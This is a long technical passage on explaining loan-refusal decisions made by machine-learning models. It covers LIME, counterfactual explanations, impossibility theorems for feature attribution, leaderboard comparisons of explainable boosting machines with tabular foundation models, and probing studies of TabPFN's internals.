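The small readable model that LIME fits around one case is usually a linear formula. The software invents applicants similar to the real one, gets the model's prediction *f*(*z*) for each invented applicant *z*, and chooses an intercept *b* and weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *b* − *w*·*z*]²

where π(*z*) is larger for invented applicants closer to the real one. It usually also penalises large weights or limits their number to keep the formula short.

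The applicant in the loan example has two missed payments and an income of 30,000. A fit over a very small neighbourhood around that point would give the slope of the risk curve there. Each missed payment would add about 9.1 percentage points of risk, and each extra 10,000 of income would subtract about 5.7.

If she used these weights to work out how to get from 13% to the lender's limit of 10%, she would calculate that she needs about 5,320 more income. But the true risk curve flattens as the risk falls, so that income would only lower her risk to 10.3%, and the lender would refuse her again. LIME fitted the explanation near her current risk of 13%, where it is accurate, but it is slightly wrong near 10%. A wider neighbourhood would give a different line, and nothing in her data determines how wide it should be.

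### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids this by searching for an application that the model accepts. In the strict definition, it finds the smallest change *v* for which the decision on *x* + *v* differs from the decision on *x*. In the loan formula, a risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.197, and the applicant's log-odds are −1.9. Dividing the difference of 0.297 by the income weight of 0.5 gives 0.594, which corresponds to about 5,940 in additional income. The model would also accept her with one fewer missed payment, since her risk would then be about 6%.

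Many other answers are also valid. She would pass with one missed payment and an income of about 19,940, or with no missed payments and an income of about 3,940. The smallest change depends on the units. If the lender records income in tens of thousands, a raise of 5,940 is a change of 0.59, which is smaller than a change of one missed payment. In single units of currency, the same raise is a change of 5,940, which is much larger. Somebody has to decide how much income counts as equivalent to one missed payment, because the model doesn't determine this.

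The choice matters for advice. The applicant cannot undo a payment that she missed, so that counterfactual helps her only if the record is wrong, in which case it identifies the entry to contest. The income counterfactual gives her something to aim for, but it assumes that everything else stays the same and that the lender will still be using the same model when she applies again. In a model with more columns, if she changed jobs to earn more, her shorter time with the new employer might cancel the benefit of the higher income.

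Even if all these assumptions hold, an opaque model might accept an income of 35,940 and refuse one of 37,000. The loan formula cannot do this because its risk always falls as income rises. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are provably the nearest points with a different outcome, from weak ones, which only have a different outcome. A strong counterfactual shows that every closer application would also be refused, while a weak one shows the result for a single point. Practical programs search by rules of thumb, so they find weak ones.

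### Why methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting accounts of the same decision even when the model is completely readable. Suppose the average borrower has one missed payment and an income of 40,000. Three reasonable ways of explaining the refused applicant's log-odds then give these results:

| Account | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the formula | +1.6 | −1.5 |
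| Interventional Shapley values | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Local slope, which LIME estimates | +0.8 per payment | −0.5 per 10,000 |

Income raises her risk in one row and lowers it in the others, but all the rows are correct. The Shapley value is positive because her income is below average, and the slope is negative because more income would reduce her risk. Someone who sees only "income: +0.5" and "income: −0.5" could easily mistake them for conflicting answers to the same question.

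Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen explanations disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Most compared which columns ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, rather than the numbers themselves, because they knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales.

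Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top *k* columns that two explanations have in common. If the top two columns are missed payments and income for one method, but missed payments and existing debts for another, the agreement is one half. They tested six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed across several types of model.

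When explanations disagree, it is hard to tell which is more faithful to the model. Measuring faithfulness directly requires knowing what matters in the model, and a lender who knew that would hardly need the explanation. One indirect test removes the supposedly important columns, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. However, an outside auditor often can't retrain the model, and the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.

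*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanations as well as for accuracy. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods that share an assumption can both be misleading.

### What attributions cannot establish

Suppose an explanation gives the applicant's income a positive share of her risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for flexible models, this share does not justify concluding that raising her income, or lowering it, would reduce the risk.

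Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-column functions, each column's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

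For example, in a model whose only input is income, completeness requires the share attributed to income to equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average risk. If these are 13% and 8%, the share is 5 percentage points. Suppose the applicant earns about 30,000, and the model is changed so that risk rises with income near that level instead of falling, while her own prediction stays at 13%. The average may shift a little, but a small adjustment to the predictions for much richer borrowers brings it back to 8%. The share is still 5 points, but earning slightly more now raises her predicted risk.

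The general proof needs two assumptions. The data used for the average must include cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, so that there is somewhere to make the adjustment. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the adjusted ones, as it is for neural networks of moderate size. Under these assumptions, any test that infers local behaviour from the attribution satisfies

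specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A guaranteed test has to work for every model in the class, including very odd ones. Real lenders do not choose their models to defeat an explanation method, so the theorem alone does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on this. They first considered simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random *a*, and proved that under certain conditions the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

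They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results about as well as chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better, which makes sense because the experiment tested small changes. On images, no method did well. The networks for tabular data were small, so the experiment provides little evidence about boosted trees or tabular foundation models.

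The same paper recommends the more direct approach of querying the model. To find out whether a 5% change in one input can move the prediction by more than one percentage point, an auditor can try random values in that range. If the prediction never changes faster than the input, the paper's formula implies that five queries detect such an effect with at least 92% probability and no false alarms. For ten inputs that vary together, the number of queries rises to roughly 20,000. That many queries are feasible on a fast model, but not for an applicant, who gets one answer.

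### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, generalise the problem beyond attributions. Their definition starts from a list of every model that the applicant considers possible and that gives her a risk of 13%. When she receives an explanation, she can cross out the models that would have produced a different one. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, on some sample of other cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the full list could. An explanation that only repeats the 13% is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because every model on the list would have produced it.

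By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate any finite number of other applicants in tiny regions and give each of them any prediction, without changing the SHAP values for the applicant being explained. Slopes are uninformative for smooth functions in general, and weak counterfactuals are uninformative for both smooth functions and trees of unlimited depth. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

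The same methods become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough. For SHAP and weak counterfactuals, knowing a limit on the tree's depth is enough. For a weak counterfactual on a continuous model, it is also enough to know the risk at the counterfactual and how fast risk can change. If the lender reports a risk of 9% there and guarantees that risk never changes by more than one percentage point per 1,000 of income, the applicant knows that an income up to 1,000 higher or lower would also pass.

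The positive results are weaker than they may sound. A boosted-tree model with 500 trees of depth six has limited depth, because it can be rewritten as a single tree of depth 3,000 at most. But the proof for models of depth *K* uses a sample of more than 2*ᴷ* cases, and 2³⁰⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. An explanation can therefore count as "informative" while giving the applicant almost no information. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much an explanation reveals to future work.

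### Rankings that change with retraining

Another recent theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), concerns ranking columns by importance when some carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Training the same kind of model twice with different random seeds can produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally good, that relies more on the ratio.

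A ranking that puts income first for both models is unfaithful to one of them, while a ranking that follows each model is unstable because it changes with the seed. Calling the two columns a tie avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. So when equally good models order the columns differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument takes four lines and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

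They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties where the data cannot separate two columns. This suits a scientist who wants to know which columns matter for default in general. It is less suitable for the refused applicant, because her refusal came from a single model, and a ranking faithful to that model may be more useful to her than a stable one.

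Exact SHAP values have a related problem with duplicate columns. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that as one column becomes a copy of another, the SHAP values need not approach the values obtained by treating the two as one column. A lender that stores income twice, as monthly and yearly figures, could therefore change its explanations without adding any information.

### The case for narrower questions

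Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept all these theorems and reply that they refute only an excessive expectation of what explanations can do. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation to a mean or a p-value. Each condenses something large into a few numbers and is useful to people who know which question it answers. The mean, for example, is useful even though it doesn't show how skewed a distribution is.

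This defence works better for some methods than for others. Bordt and colleagues think counterfactuals can be used to answer a clear question, namely what would have to change to get a different prediction. They are much more critical of attributions. Many attribution methods are meant to measure which columns are "important", but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues advise auditors who want to know whether a model is fair to use a measure of fairness rather than infer it from an explanation.

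Two of these authors, Bordt and von Luxburg, also worked on the paper by Günther and colleagues, which calls weak counterfactuals uninformative for complex models. The two positions are compatible because a counterfactual gives the correct decision for one altered application, and the theorem shows only that this does not determine the decision on others. Günther and colleagues also accept that explanations can be useful hints for exploring data or looking for bugs, because a wrong hint there does little harm and the user can check it.

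Shapley values also have a precise meaning when a model is a sum of one-column curves. A column's interventional Shapley value is then the height of its curve at the applicant's entry in that column, minus the curve's average height. From the value for income, an applicant can see exactly how her income compares with other people's incomes in the model's calculation. If the curve is jagged, she still can't work out what a raise would do without seeing the curve itself.

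With an opaque model, a lender can answer that question by running the model again with her income raised by 6,000, then by 7,000, 8,000 and so on, and telling her the range of increases for which the model would accept her. This takes a few extra predictions and no theory of importance, but the lender has to be willing to run them or let someone else do so.

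## Benchmark comparisons of readable and opaque models

A lender that uses a readable model can explain a refusal without a post-hoc method. But if the readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the lender will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who will default. The difference in accuracy depends heavily on the data and on which readable model the lender picks.

### The argument that accuracy need not suffer

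Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. She argues that boosted trees and neural networks often do no significantly better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data are well-prepared tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as income or missed payments. She allows that some high-stakes decision might need an opaque model, but had not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

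Some of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team improved performance much more by reading the results, correcting the data and fitting the models again. Its most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful inputs. Rudin also cites three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences that predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

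She is scornful of a well-known diagram from DARPA, the American military research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The axes have no units, and the curve is not based on data. She also questions whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network. The same objection applies to any modern comparison in which the only readable model is a plain linear formula.

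Advocates of readable models also have a theoretical reason to expect near-ties. A table of past cases is rarely enough to identify one best model. Suppose a lender tests several models on 1,000 past loans and the best gets 80% right. The standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish this model from one that gets 79%. Statisticians call the models that do nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

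That makes a readable model likely but not certain. If a table has strong, complicated patterns, the set may contain only complicated models. Even when it includes a simple one, somebody still has to find it.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

A fair test needs a modern readable model, and benchmarks usually include the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and two colleagues published the design behind it in 2013. For a yes-or-no outcome, an EBM computes

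log-odds = β₀ + Σ*ⱼ* *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

Here β₀ is a constant, each *fⱼ* is a curve for one column, and each *fⱼₖ* is a surface for a pair of columns. The loan formula is the special case in which the curves are straight lines and there are no surfaces.

The software builds the curves by boosting, as XGBoost does, but each small tree may use only one column. It cycles through the columns many times, adding a tree for missed payments, then one for income, and so on. All the trees for income then add up to a single stepped curve, which can rise, flatten or dip to fit the data. Ordinary boosted trees cannot be added up into one curve per column because each tree mixes several columns. Finally, the software looks for the pairs of columns that would reduce the remaining errors most and fits surfaces for a limited number of them.

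For the applicant with two missed payments and an income of 30,000, an EBM might start at −2.8, add 0.5 for the missed payments, 0.3 for the income and 0.1 for the combination. The sum is −1.9, which again gives a risk of 13%. She could also see how a raise would change her predicted risk from the income curve and the surface for the pair.

A person can study the whole model if the table has few enough columns. A model with twenty columns and ten pairs has 30 graphs, which an auditor could study in an afternoon. One benchmark dataset on biological responses to chemicals has 1,777 columns, which would produce too many curves for anyone to study. The curves are also harder to interpret when two columns contain much the same information, because the software can divide the effect between them in many ways.

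### The TabArena leaderboard

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) describe a public leaderboard that they keep up to date. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Each had to come from a real prediction task, have between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and suit a random split into training and test cases. They run most conventional models in three versions: with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and as a weighted combination of models with different settings.

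The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one method's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 91% for a gap of 400 points. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report on their own foundation model, print the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. These are some of them:

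| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default | 1957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2, default | 1948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5, default | 1859 | 7.6% |
| TabFM, default | 1781 | 6.6% |
| XGBoost, combination | 1359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, combination | 1254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, best settings | 1220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, combination | 988 | 33.8% |

The top four are tabular foundation models. Based on the ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the best EBM about 98% of the time and TabFM about 95%, while XGBoost should beat it only 65% of the time. Choosing an EBM used to mean giving up rather few wins to boosted trees, but it now means giving up many more to the foundation models.

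The figure of 1254 slightly overstates how well readable models perform. It comes from a combination of several EBMs. AutoGluon, the software that TabArena runs on, averages their probabilities rather than their log-odds, so the applicant's risk is no longer an exact sum of curve heights. Even the versions with a single group of settings average eight copies trained on different parts of the data, so a lender that wants one set of graphs would probably get a little less than 1220.

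The type of outcome also matters. In the 38 classification datasets, where the model predicts a category such as "will default", the best EBM scores 1302 and XGBoost 1365, so XGBoost should win only 59% of the time. In the 13 regression datasets, where the model predicts an amount, the EBM scores 1150, compared with 1444 for XGBoost, 2395 for Kumo-Tabular and 435 for the best linear model. Thirteen datasets are few, and the EBM's score could be almost 190 points lower within its error range, but its gap of over 1,200 points to Kumo-Tabular is too wide for chance to explain.

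The leading model has changed quickly. In an earlier table, from June 2025, Erickson and colleagues gave 1569 points to the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, and 1292 to the best EBM. That table covers all 51 datasets, but two of the foundation models could not run on some of them and received the default random forest's results there. The gap between the best EBM and the leader grew from 277 points to 703 in 16 months.

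Ratings from the two dates are not directly comparable, because a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool. RealMLP dropped from 1569 to 1476, and its lead over the EBM shrank from 277 points to 221. The wider gap between the top models and the EBM thus comes from new foundation models, not from any decline in EBMs.

Several of the people who run TabArena have an interest in the results, including Erickson and Purucker, who are now listed among the developers of TabPFN-3.5. But competing models from Kumo and LimiX were ahead of TabPFN-3.5 in October, and anyone can download and check the results, so there is little reason to suspect that this interest explains the overall pattern.

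EBMs do better on speed. In the 2025 tests, an EBM with default settings took about five seconds to train per 1,000 rows and 0.04 seconds to predict 1,000 cases, on ordinary processors. Prior Labs measured 0.44 seconds for the same number of predictions with TabPFN-3.5 and seven seconds with TabFM, both on a graphics processor. Searching for better EBM settings took over 20 minutes per 1,000 rows and raised the rating by only 34 points.

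### How large the differences are

Elo counts wins of any size. A model that beats an EBM by a hair on every dataset gets the same rating as one that halves its errors. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report *improvability*, which for one dataset is

(error − lowest error) / error

where the lowest error is that of the best method on that dataset. They average this over all datasets. The best EBM's 20.6% means that a user who always switched to the best method would cut the error by about a fifth on average. No single model achieves this, since different methods win on different datasets, and even Kumo-Tabular has an improvability of 4.4%.

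For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC, where the AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20, and cutting that by 20.6% would raise the AUC to 0.84, a difference most lenders would notice. But the measure can also make trivial differences look large. Raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 would cut the error by a third. Prior Labs found that two nearly solved datasets, one on contaminated hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies, accounted for most of the difference in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and an extended version of TabFM.

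In 2025, Erickson and colleagues published scores for each dataset, including several on credit and medicine. The table gives the scores for the best version of each type of model. The last two rows use log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better.

| Outcome | Cases | Measure | Linear | EBM | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
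| Serious payment trouble (Give Me Some Credit) | 150,000 | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on a home-equity credit line | 10,459 | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on a credit card | 30,000 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 768 | AUC | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Complications after a heart attack | 1,699 | Log-loss | 0.589 | 0.445 | 0.430 |
| Level of risk in pregnancy | 1,014 | Log-loss | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.405 |

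On the three credit datasets, the EBM closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best one. Out of 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who got into serious trouble and one who did not, the best models ranked 867 correctly and the EBM 865, a difference about equal to the reported uncertainty. On another dataset, of 1,723 customers to be classified as good or bad, an EBM with default settings scored highest, but its lead was much smaller than the margin of error.

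These results fit Rudin's claim well, at least in comparisons with the opaque models of 2025. They also support her complaint about comparisons that use weak readable models. Someone who had compared the opaque models only with a linear formula would have concluded that readability lowers AUC by four percentage points on the credit card data, but the actual drop is less than half a point.

The pregnancy dataset is a clear exception. The EBM's log-loss of 0.557 means that it gave the correct risk level a probability of about 57% (a geometric average), while the best model, a foundation model called TabDPT, gave it 67%. A clinic that chose the EBM for its readability would get noticeably worse predictions. The gap is even wider in a physical problem, predicting noise from aircraft wing sections, where the EBM's typical error was 1.94, against 1.07 for an early version of TabPFN.

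The EBM may be less accurate here partly because it lacks a formula that acousticians already know. The Strouhal number, which a coding agent added to help TabFM on this dataset, is a ratio that combines three columns. Each term in an EBM uses at most two columns, so the model cannot in general represent an effect that depends on all three together. If an engineer added the ratio as a column, however, the EBM could learn a curve for it.

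The 2025 scores predate TabFM, TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo-Tabular. The best EBM's average improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% by October 2026, mostly because the best competitors improved, so the gaps must have widened on some datasets. The averages do not show whether the credit datasets are among those.

### Later periods, new groups and very large tables

A lender learns from loans made in past years and predicts what will happen to loans made next year, when interest rates and its customers may have changed. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left such data out of TabArena, which includes only datasets suited to random division. Of the datasets that met all their other criteria, 51 suited random division and 68 did not, so the benchmark covers less than half of the realistic tables they found.

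Purucker and other colleagues have since built BeyondArena to fill this gap. It has 142 datasets, 27 of them with more than 100,000 rows. In some datasets, the test cases come from a later period than the training cases. In others, they come from a new group, such as a hospital not in the training data.

The October 2026 BeyondArena leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues print has no EBM entry. Its only clearly readable models are linear, so it cannot show how much predictive performance is lost by using a good readable model on this kind of data. The best linear model has 908 points, on a scale that sets XGBoost with default settings at 1000. Kumo-Tabular leads with 1429, which implies that it should beat the linear model 95% of the time.

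Linear models still trail on BeyondArena, but by less than on TabArena. The ratings imply that the best one should beat default XGBoost 37% of the time on BeyondArena, compared with 22% on TabArena. The datasets and opponents differ, so this is only a hint that simple formulas may lose less when the test cases are unlike the training cases. One possible reason is that a complicated pattern in the training data, such as last year's loans, may not hold in this year's cases.

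In Prior Labs' own BeyondArena tests in September 2026, tuned combinations of conventional neural networks still did best, ahead of foundation models, on the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the others on grouped and time-ordered data. The winning networks are as opaque as TabPFN, so a lender that chose them would gain accuracy but not readability.

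Choices in the evaluation can also change which model ranks first. BeyondArena's standard procedure removes the column that identifies the group, such as the name of the hospital. Prior Labs argued that this puts foundation models at a disadvantage, since the groups can still be used to choose settings for conventional models. It put the column back for datasets in which outcomes vary within a group. TabPFN-3.5 then rose from sixth place to first on grouped data, excluding the largest tables.

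### Noise, and errors that a score does not reveal

Much of what decides whether a borrower repays happens after the application, such as an illness or a lost job. No model can predict these events from the form, which limits how much a more complex model can improve predictions. Suppose half of all applicants have a true risk of 5% and the other half a true risk of 15%. A model that assigned every applicant their true risk would still have an AUC of only 0.64, because most people in the riskier half repay and some in the safer half default. A network with 400 million weights could not do better than any readable model that separated the two halves, since that model would also reach 0.64.

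This may be why such different models score so similarly on the credit datasets. Foundation models may also be weaker on noisy data. Before training their model, Cheng and colleagues discard synthetic tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict. They warn that this may leave the model less prepared for noisy datasets with weak signals, and they say many real datasets are like this. They have not measured the effect, and other developers may filter their tables differently.

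Benchmark scores also don't reveal when a column is wrong in the same way in the training and test data, and a model that learns the error can score higher for it. The misleading asthma rule from the pneumonia study would have scored well on held-out records from the same hospitals. In an EBM, the same mistake would appear as a drop in the curve for asthma, where a doctor could question it and a builder could remove it without changing the rest of the model.

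Long lists of inputs also leave more room for typing errors, which test data may hide. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for a rule that needs three entries. A short model's accuracy may therefore fall less far behind a long model's in an office than in a benchmark, though a small typing error need not change the decision.

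Advocates of readable models can thus accept all the leaderboard ratings and still dispute what follows from them. TabArena compares models on fixed tables, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that constructing better columns could change the ranking. In Rudin's account of the New York project, the readable models gained their advantage from better columns. But better columns help opaque models too, as the coding agents' work with TabFM showed, and nobody had to read the network first. To settle this, someone would need to give two teams the same raw data and the same amount of time, one with EBMs and the other with a foundation model, and compare their results on later cases.

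A lender can compare the two kinds of model on its own loans without waiting for that experiment. Rudin herself accepts using an opaque model to find out what performance is possible before settling on a readable one, and a foundation model makes this easy. The lender could hold back its most recent loans, have TabFM predict them with one SQL statement, and compare the result with an EBM's. If TabFM's AUC is 0.79 and the EBM's is 0.785, the lender would give up roughly 0.005 in AUC for a model that its customers and auditors can read. If TabFM's AUC is 0.90 instead, the EBM is missing something, and the lender can start looking for it in the loans on which the two models disagree most.

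## Laboratory attempts to open tabular foundation models

If TabFM is far more accurate on the lender's loans than any readable model, the lender may want to use it anyway. It then needs to know what anyone can find out about such a network. Some researchers study the internals of existing tabular foundation models, and others rebuild the models so that a person can follow part of the calculation. Nearly all of this work requires the weights, so a lender could try it on a downloaded model but not on the TabFM it calls through BigQuery.

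### Probing TabPFN

Each layer of a network turns a case into a new list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* tests whether the activations at one layer contain a particular quantity. The researcher runs many cases through the network, records the activations *h*, and fits a formula *w*·*h* + *b* that predicts the quantity from them. She then computes the formula's *R*² on new cases, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

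In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN v2 a table with columns *a*, *b* and *c* and the outcome *z* = *a*·*b* + *c*, then used a probe to look for the product *a*·*b*, which is not in any column. The probe's score rose sharply at layer 6, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped at the final layer. More complex probes did worse, which the researchers take as evidence that the network stores the product in a simple form. Another probe could read the answer *z* from layer 5, but on a linear task the network's own output stage could not produce the right answer from the activations until about layer 8.

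Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN follows the mathematical order of operations, multiplying before it adds. Their results support this only weakly, because the probe for the answer already succeeds at layer 5, one layer before the probe for the product improves sharply. The results show more clearly that TabPFN computes the product.

A second experiment matters more to an auditor, who wants to find out how much weight the network gives to missed payments. The researchers made many tables with outcomes *z* = α*x* + β*y*, using different values of α and β, and ran TabPFN on each table separately. A probe fitted to the pooled activations could not recover α and β, even on the cases used to fit it. When they merged the tables into one and added a column showing which pair of values applied, the probe could recover them. But they suspect that the probe recognised which group each case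 belonged to and matched it to that group's values, rather than reading the values themselves from the activations.

TabPFN therefore seems to represent the same kind of weight differently for each table, so an auditor cannot build one probe and use it on every table. She could fit a new probe to the lender's table, but she would need the true weight of missed payments, which nobody knows for real loans. She could instead look for a quantity she can calculate herself, such as the ratio of debt to income. The experiments used only short arithmetic formulas, so they don't show how well this would work on noisy records.

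Even a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations. It might find an applicant's place of birth there because the table has a column for it. To learn whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to interfere with the calculation and see whether the prediction changes.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, disabled TabPFN-2.5's attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer, one at a time. On a table where the outcome was *a*·*b* + *c*, the most important head was in the first of 18 layers. Disabling it had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head. On a table with 50 columns, where the outcome was the square of their sum, the most important head was in the 17th layer, though one in the first layer was almost as important. Two artificial tables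 are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a map of the important parts for one table may be wrong for another.

The same experiment casts doubt on the popular shortcut of looking at where the attention goes. Another head in the first layer concentrated its attention just as narrowly as the important one, but disabling that other head changed almost nothing. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's attention concentrates on the two informative columns by the last layer when the other columns are random. This is a reasonable clue to why the predictions stay accurate, but heavy attention to a column doesn't prove that the column determined the result.

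### Simple rules that imitate the network

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for short rules that reproduce a network's predictions on 49 datasets, most of them real. For TabPFN v2, the best rule is a vote in which each past case counts toward its own outcome, weighted by the attention it receives from the new case at layer 9. The resulting probabilities correlate with the network's own at 0.89 on average. When the researchers made all the weights at that layer equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common outcome. The network therefore depends on these weights, at least for this kind of prediction.

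TabICLv2, a competing model, needs a different rule. This rule averages the final vectors of the past cases with each outcome, then picks the outcome whose average is closest to the new case. It reaches 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the full network, while the voting rule reaches only 47% on this model. Two networks with nearly equal scores can need quite different inspection tools, so an auditor would have to find out which rule, if any, suits TabFM.

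If a lender using TabPFN v2 gives a refused applicant the list of past loans with the most votes, that list, like other post-hoc explanations, may not show how the network reached its prediction. The vote is right on 80.4% of cases and the network on 85.4%, so the two must disagree on some applicants. Biloš and colleagues say that their rules describe the network's behaviour and are not claims about its internal computation.

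The study is more useful to builders. It found that reordering a table's columns could change accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and traced the effect in TabPFN v2 to one matrix of weights. Setting that matrix to zero kept predictions exactly the same when columns swapped places within the pairs the network reads together, or when whole pairs moved, and it did not lower average accuracy. A builder could have found the fault by testing the model only from outside, but would not have known which weights to change.

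Builders might also shrink these networks. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found much repetition between layers in several of the six models they studied. They built a small network that applies a single layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as the original with 20% of the weights. The smaller network needs less storage, but a person still could not follow its computation.

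In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026), who work in risk management at the Canadian lender TD Bank, tried to use the activations to warn of bad predictions. At each layer of TabPFN v2, they linked every case to its four nearest neighbours and tracked how the cases split into separate groups. They used artificial data with known probabilities so they could measure how far the network's confidence was from the truth. In 45 runs on points scattered around a distorted circle, the amount of splitting had a rank correlation of 0.92 with this error. The average error grew from 0.022 on the easiest versions to 0.244 on the hardest.

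The warning applies to a whole table and does not identify the applicants whose predictions are wrong. A lender that knows how its past loans turned out can also measure errors directly by holding back some of those loans for testing. The method would be most useful where outcomes take years to arrive, but the researchers have not yet shown that it works on such data.

### KernelICL and the cost of a short list

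KernelICL, the method of predicting from weighted past cases in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, builds the vote into the network. Its developers took TabICL, an earlier version of TabICLv2, and replaced the opaque final step with a weighted average:

*ŷ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢyᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = *K*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*xᵢ*)) / Σ*ⱼ* *K*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*xⱼ*))

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if past borrower *i* defaulted and 0 if not, *h* is the network's vector of 512 numbers for a borrower, and *K* measures how similar two vectors are. In the Gaussian version, *K* is exp(−γ × squared distance), so every past borrower counts, and closer ones count more. In the nearest-neighbour version, the *k* closest borrowers count equally and the rest don't count. This formula gives the model's actual prediction, unlike the voting rule for TabPFN v2.

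Perplexity, the paper's measure of inspectability, also gives an effective number of past cases when the weights are unequal. If three borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum −Σ *w* log *w* is 1.04 and the perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83. This is slightly less than three because one borrower counts for more than the others. Dividing the perplexity by the number of past cases in the table gives the share of the table that a prediction effectively uses.

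The developers tested KernelICL on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of past cases behind a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | not applicable |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| KernelICL, tuned number of neighbours | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| KernelICL, five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 80.99% | not applicable |

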